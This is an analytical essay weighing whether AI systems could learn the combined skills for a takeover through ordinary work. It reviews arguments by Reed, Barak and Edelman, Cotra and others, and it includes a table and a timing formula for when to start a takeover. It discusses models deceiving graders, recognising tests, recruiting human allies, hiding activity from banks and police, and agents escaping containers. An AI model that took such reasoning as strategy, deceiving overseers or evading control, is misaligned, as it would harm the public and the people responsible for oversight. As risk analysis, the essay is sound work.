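Evidence from humans doesn't settle whether an AI system needs dedicated practice at combining skills or can learn to combine them while doing other work, because copies of one AI model might avoid some of the problems that Eagle Claw's crews had. Writers on AI have argued both ways, though several of them were not thinking mainly of takeover.

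### Reed's case for practice

Reed's May 2026 essay contains the most detailed argument that practice is necessary. Reed argues against a common forecast that AI systems will take over AI research, improve themselves inside a data center and soon outdo people at everything. Reed expects such systems to excel mainly at the tests they use to measure their progress. The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

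Reed starts from the uneven abilities of current models, which can outscore law graduates on the bar exam but can't come close to practicing law. Reed attributes this to models getting good at what they practice, with little of that skill spreading to other tasks. Companies' spending fits this explanation. Mechanize, which builds practice tasks for AI developers, says an engineer spends a week on each one to address a single observed failure. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, November 2026) put the industry that sells such tasks at $10 billion. The industry's experts build simulated offices for jobs as narrow as a cross-border leveraged buyout. If skill at one kind of deal carried over easily to the next, developers would have little need to buy thousands of these tasks.

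Reed adds that, for most jobs, the training text describes the work but doesn't record anyone doing it. Code is the main exception, because a program in a public archive is itself the finished work. A founder's memoir about raising money leaves out most of what people said and noticed in the meetings. Reed compares training on such text to teaching a chess program with commentary instead of games. Claude can write convincing advice about the board game Dominion but isn't great at playing it, because its training rewarded advice that looked good.

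Reed thinks a faster learner would not help, because the relevant data often doesn't exist, and ten times as much learning from no data is still none. This step is less secure than it looks. Suppose that an hour of some related activity is worth r hours of practice at the task itself. A system with n hours of the related activity then has the equivalent of

E = r × n

hours of practice. At r = 0.001, a million hours of business negotiation would be worth 1,000 hours of whatever negotiation a takeover requires. Reed's conclusion follows only if r is zero, or so small that no realistic n can make up for it. A more sample-efficient learner may also get more out of loosely related experience, which would raise r. In the string experiment, practice at combining functions did help with arithmetic, though not by much. The formula is too generous to the decomposition reply in one respect, however,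 since some lessons may never come up in related work, no matter how much of it a system does.

Simulated practice is limited because a system in a data center, without access to the real task, can only judge its improvement using a substitute. Even in software, which is the easy case, project maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. Reed's deeper objection is that nobody can collect data in advance on how other people will react. A rival's response to a price cut, for example, doesn't exist until the rival acts. Reed credits the economists Hayek and Mises with this point and illustrates it with Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours. Reed spends weeks preparing for a game, and the plan is useless within about five minutes of play. Reed's optimistic forecast is that the plans of a misaligned system that broke out of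 a data center would fail in much the same way.

Only part of this argument applies to takeover. Reed does not think superintelligence is impossible, and expects AI systems to acquire most skills through use in the real economy. The argument therefore doesn't cover a system that has bought, sold and negotiated for thousands of companies, if those companies share their data with its developer. But the point about other people's reactions applies more strongly to takeover than to business. AI systems will eventually learn from wide use how customers in nearly every industry respond to a price rise, but not how a finance ministry, a telephone company and an army respond to an AI system that is seizing power, because those institutions have never faced one.

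An AI system might not need to know this beforehand if it could learn fast enough during the attempt. Reed doubts that anyone could develop such a good learning method without a wide range of real problems to test it on. This seems to be the weakest step in the argument. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, suggests measures of learning ability that require no access to the economy, such as how fast a system masters a video game it has never seen. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, still expects that AI systems in 2027 will be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online game store. But most games show the player how well things are going and allow another attempt.

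### Barak and Edelman on long-term strategy

In the days of GPT-3, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that even a system good at combining the skills might gain little from it. They accepted that AI systems would come to outperform people at software engineering, hacking and marketing, but expected a much smaller advantage at strategy, because prediction gets harder the further ahead it reaches. A supercomputer easily beats a rule of thumb at forecasting tomorrow's weather, but for a day several months away, the seasonal average does about as well as the supercomputer. Barak and Edelman think companies and countries behave similarly, so beyond some point extra intelligence provides no extra foresight.

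They support this with scores from Swedish army entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, while heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 above and members of parliament about 0.7. If leadership depended mainly on the ability to process information, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent of scorers. But these are differences among people, so they are little evidence about a system that could read all of a company's email every morning.

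The weather comparison also leaves out frequent course correction, which is important for integration. A ship's captain cannot forecast next month's storms, but one who gets a better forecast every day and changes course will usually arrive sooner. Barak and Edelman argue mainly against elaborate plans that depend on a long tree of moves and countermoves. Much of integration is short-range adjustment, such as deciding what to do this week about a frozen bank account, and their reasoning implies that AI systems have a larger advantage there.

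They also explain why long-term strategy is hard to train. If any action can lead to a dead end and the reward comes only after the last action, the chance of reaching the reward falls exponentially with the number of actions, much as in the half-life model. Developers have since made more progress on long tasks than this argument suggests, partly because models now recover from many of their mistakes. But developers can restart those tasks from the same point as often as they like, which isn't possible with the projects Barak and Edelman think a takeover might require, such as winning political campaigns in several countries or building laboratories without being noticed.

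Their point about the opponent has held up better. They compare a company run by an AI chief executive with one whose human chief executive has AI engineers and advisers, and they doubt that the first would have much of an advantage. People resisting a takeover would also have AI systems to help them. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who expects AI to transform the economy gradually, made a similar argument in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*. He said that success in business means having an edge over rivals, and that a system available to every rival provides none. Cotra replied that people might then stay competitive only by letting AI make all their decisions. Narayanan agreed that the world was heading that way, but was not sure that this was a safety risk. Such reliance on AI could be decisive in a takeover, because a system would not have to outwit its opponents' advisers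 if they were copies of itself.

Barak and Edelman seem to have been wrong to doubt that intelligence helps much with persuasion. Their reason was that being smarter than a dog does little to help a person take its bone. AI systems have since beaten elite debaters at changing strangers' minds, at least in short conversations.

Barak later objected to treating takeover as a single event. The abilities it involves will probably mature at different times, and Barak expects any tendency to act covertly to change gradually from one model to the next. Small versions of the problem should therefore give people warning long before a large one. But the same view is a problem for the rehearsal objection, because if no sharp line separates ordinary work from takeover, AI systems may practice the early stages by doing their jobs. Barak also accepted that if all the models built into the world's infrastructure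 suddenly turned malicious together, they could do almost unlimited damage. They would need relatively little strategy to do so.

### The case that ordinary work is enough

The most direct reply to Reed is that companies will pay for AI systems to practice combining skills. A reader made this reply to the physicist who used Bobby Fischer as an example. Developers will want AI systems that can plan, run large organizations, protect computers and get people to cooperate. The reader suggested that taking control of humanity has far more in common with running a multinational corporation than playing chess has with judging conspiracy theories.

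Another reader answered that people train in all these areas too, yet nobody is outstanding in every one. This reader argued that a conqueror would have to be close to the best at each, and thought it extremely unlikely that a single system would outperform 99.9 percent of workers, human and AI, in all of them. The odds depend on how strongly the skills are correlated. If five skills were independent, about one candidate in 10¹⁵ would be in the top 0.1 percent for all five. If the same candidates led in every skill, it would be one in a thousand. The first reader thought that AI skills are correlated, since GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3 in almost every area at once. The other replied that people also get better at nearly everything between ages 10 and 20, and still end up as specialists. Both eventually accepted that an unspecialized AI system could overtake the best human specialists, but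 they still disagreed about how it would do against specialized AI systems.

An AI system attempting a takeover probably can't have a serious weakness in any skill where failure attracts attention. That is a lower standard than being near-best at everything, but many successful companies would not meet it. The head of a multinational doesn't have to be its best accountant, and an AI system could likewise give work to specialized copies or pay someone else to do it. But a company can survive being mediocre at something, whereas a single weakness may expose a secret takeover attempt. AI systems have had little practice at running companies so far. The businesses in Project Vend and later tests were small, and people helped with several of them.

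Practice at business would matter less if planning ability carried over from other fields. Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* gives a reason it might. A model that has to predict only wedding announcements can memorize typical sentences, but memorization isn't enough to predict every kind of text very accurately. Training on all kinds of text therefore pushes a model to learn more general things, such as how causes produce effects and how people think, which remain useful in situations it has never encountered. Cotra expected reinforcement learning on varied tasks to make planning ability general in the same way.

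Cotra and Narayanan agreed that the case for general planning would be strong if practice on games, code and simulations carried over well to messy real-world tasks. Cotra was most interested in whether it would carry over to making money, surviving in the wild and avoiding shutdown. Both recognized that this is hard to test cleanly, because outsiders don't know what a model has trained on. Narayanan added that agents do worse at tasks where mistakes matter a lot, such as shopping, than at tasks where they matter little, such as drafting a research report. The evidence since then is mixed. AI systems have made little money on their own, but OpenAI's agents organized themselves on a scale that, as far as is known, nobody taught them to.

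Reed can also no longer cite Patel for support. In December 2025, Patel shared Reed's view that developers add skills one at a time, but Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI systems to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Patel still considers current systems worse than people at almost everything. The new forecast depends on AI research, where progress is easy to measure and new methods tend to spread. For example, researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, and it turned out to work for images too. This only partly answers Reed, because a learning method can be general while each skill still needs its own data.

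Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought argues in *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (Forethought, 2026) that missing data would not stop AI systems from rapidly improving themselves. Christiano goes further in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), arguing that people might have very little chance of controlling even a system trained entirely inside a data center. Reed predicts nearly the opposite, and nobody has yet built a system that would settle the disagreement.

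In *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static* (Philosophical Multicore, 2026), Michael Dickens makes the broader argument that AI models will soon learn to do what they now do badly. He thinks this is the natural extrapolation from their recent progress, though he doesn't claim to know which skills will come next. In 2021 AI models could not reliably do arithmetic and wrote only short snippets of code, but now they program by themselves and settle century-old conjectures. Dickens is disputing the common assumption that AI will keep improving at what it already does well and remain bad at everything else, including strategic planning.

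This is a good answer to anyone who treats the failures of today's agents as permanent. It works less well against Reed. A computer can check arithmetic, code and many proofs, and Reed allows for fast progress when the work consists of text. Better evidence against Reed would be a skill that models acquired without good records or a checkable reward. Persuasion is the nearest candidate, but the AI systems in those experiments were persuading people in writing, and Reed makes an exception for some communications work.

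### The parts of integration

Ordinary work prepares an AI system much better for some parts of integration than for others. The judgments in the table are rough.

| Part of integration | Ordinary work that trains it | How close is the match? | Which side does this favor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering and timing | Software releases, project management, deliveries | Close, except where timing depends on what others suspect | Decomposition reply |
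| Allocating resources | Budgets, advertising, stock, research computing | Close | Decomposition reply |
| Coordinating many agents | Teams of agents in software and research | Close for copies of one model, loose for human allies | Mostly the decomposition reply |
| Acting in secret | Security testing, confidential deals, and training with graders that a model can fool | Fairly close for fooling a developer, poor for fooling banks and police | Neither clearly |
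| Facing a united and alerted opponent | Attack-and-defense exercises, lawsuits, election campaigns | Poor | Rehearsal objection |
| Judging when to begin | Product launches, investments | Poor | Rehearsal objection, unless power shifts gradually |

A software agent practices putting steps in order whenever it has to update a database before the program that depends on it. Much of the order in a takeover would also follow from the tasks, since a system has to rent servers before it can copy anything to them. This practice helps less when the right moment depends on other people's suspicions, because few ordinary projects involve waiting for something like a bank's fraud team to lose interest.

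Dividing up money and computing power is much the same problem whether a venture is honest or dishonest. AI systems practice it with advertising budgets and shop stock, and probably in research as well. Patel cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude led more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Cotra had asked Narayanan what it would mean if AI systems inside AI companies reached the level of team leaders, handled purchasing decisions and moved large sums of money. Narayanan called this very strong evidence that would change many of the views they had discussed. Anthropic's estimate covers research leadership, but not purchasing or moving money. In a takeover, someone might also seize the resources, and spreading them out would reduce that risk but leave more traces.

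Copies of an AI get a lot of practice coordinating because customers want teams of agents. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents chose leaders and made sacrifices for one another in the July attack. Human allies would be harder to manage. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano describes how a system trying to escape control could recruit people and play those with conflicting goals against each other. Agents have little reason to do this in ordinary work, and customers would object if they did.

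Some ordinary work requires secrecy. Security testers try not to set off alarms, and companies keep mergers quiet until they announce them, though they can still consult lawyers and bankers. AI systems may also practice secrecy by accident. Cotra argues that when graders make mistakes, a model can sometimes score higher by deceiving them, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever worked. In training, a model can get caught and start again thousands of times, which the rehearsal objection assumes an AI system could never do. Christiano adds that models can already recognize tests and adjust their behavior accordingly. But fooling a grader who reads one transcript is very different from keeping a company's story consistent for a year in front of banks, tax officials and employees.

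Opponents in ordinary work are usually divided and follow rules. A rival company can cut its prices or sue, but it can't get the police, the banks and the power company to act against a competitor at the same time. One of the closer forms of training would be a contest like the Cyber Grand Challenge, which the US military research agency DARPA ran for two years until 2016. Narayanan praises it because automated systems had to defend software against other automated systems within seconds. But no such contest prepares a system for a government that could also cut the power or arrest the system's human helpers. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, argues that seizing military power would be much harder than many people in AI safety suggest.

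However, the people opposing an AI system might not be united. Christiano points out that the system could confuse ordinary people about whether AI itself had caused a crisis or a government or technology company had abused AI. This could delay resistance, but the system would have to succeed on its first attempt, against people who were already reacting.

Judging when to begin means weighing the chance of success now against the chance later. Let p be the chance now, p′ the chance after a wait, and d the chance that something ends the opportunity in the meantime, such as discovery or replacement by a newer model. Starting now is better if

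p > (1 − d) × p′

If p is 0.3 and p′ is 0.6, waiting is better as long as d is below 0.5. A company deciding when to launch a product faces a similar choice, but it can learn from thousands of earlier launches. An AI system would have no comparable record for estimating these numbers, and OpenAI's agents were overconfident even about when their containers would restart.

The physicist who doubts AI doom expects competition to make this worse, because AI systems with different goals would threaten each other's plans. That threat raises d, so some systems might attempt a takeover too early and put people on guard. Cotra worries that if developers then trained such a system with a penalty for the attempt, it might learn to wait for a better opportunity instead of learning not to try. In that case, the training would give it practice at judging when to begin.

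When the agents choose to act matters less if power shifts gradually. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarizes a scenario of Christiano's in which agents gain control of their own company, copy themselves out of it and take control of the internet's infrastructure before they overthrow a government. Cotra's scenario relies more on people handing over their work. In either scenario, the agents could do much of this with skills they had practiced, and they would learn something about how people respond at each stage. They would face an alerted opponent only late, unless somebody noticed an earlier stage, as Hugging Face did in July.
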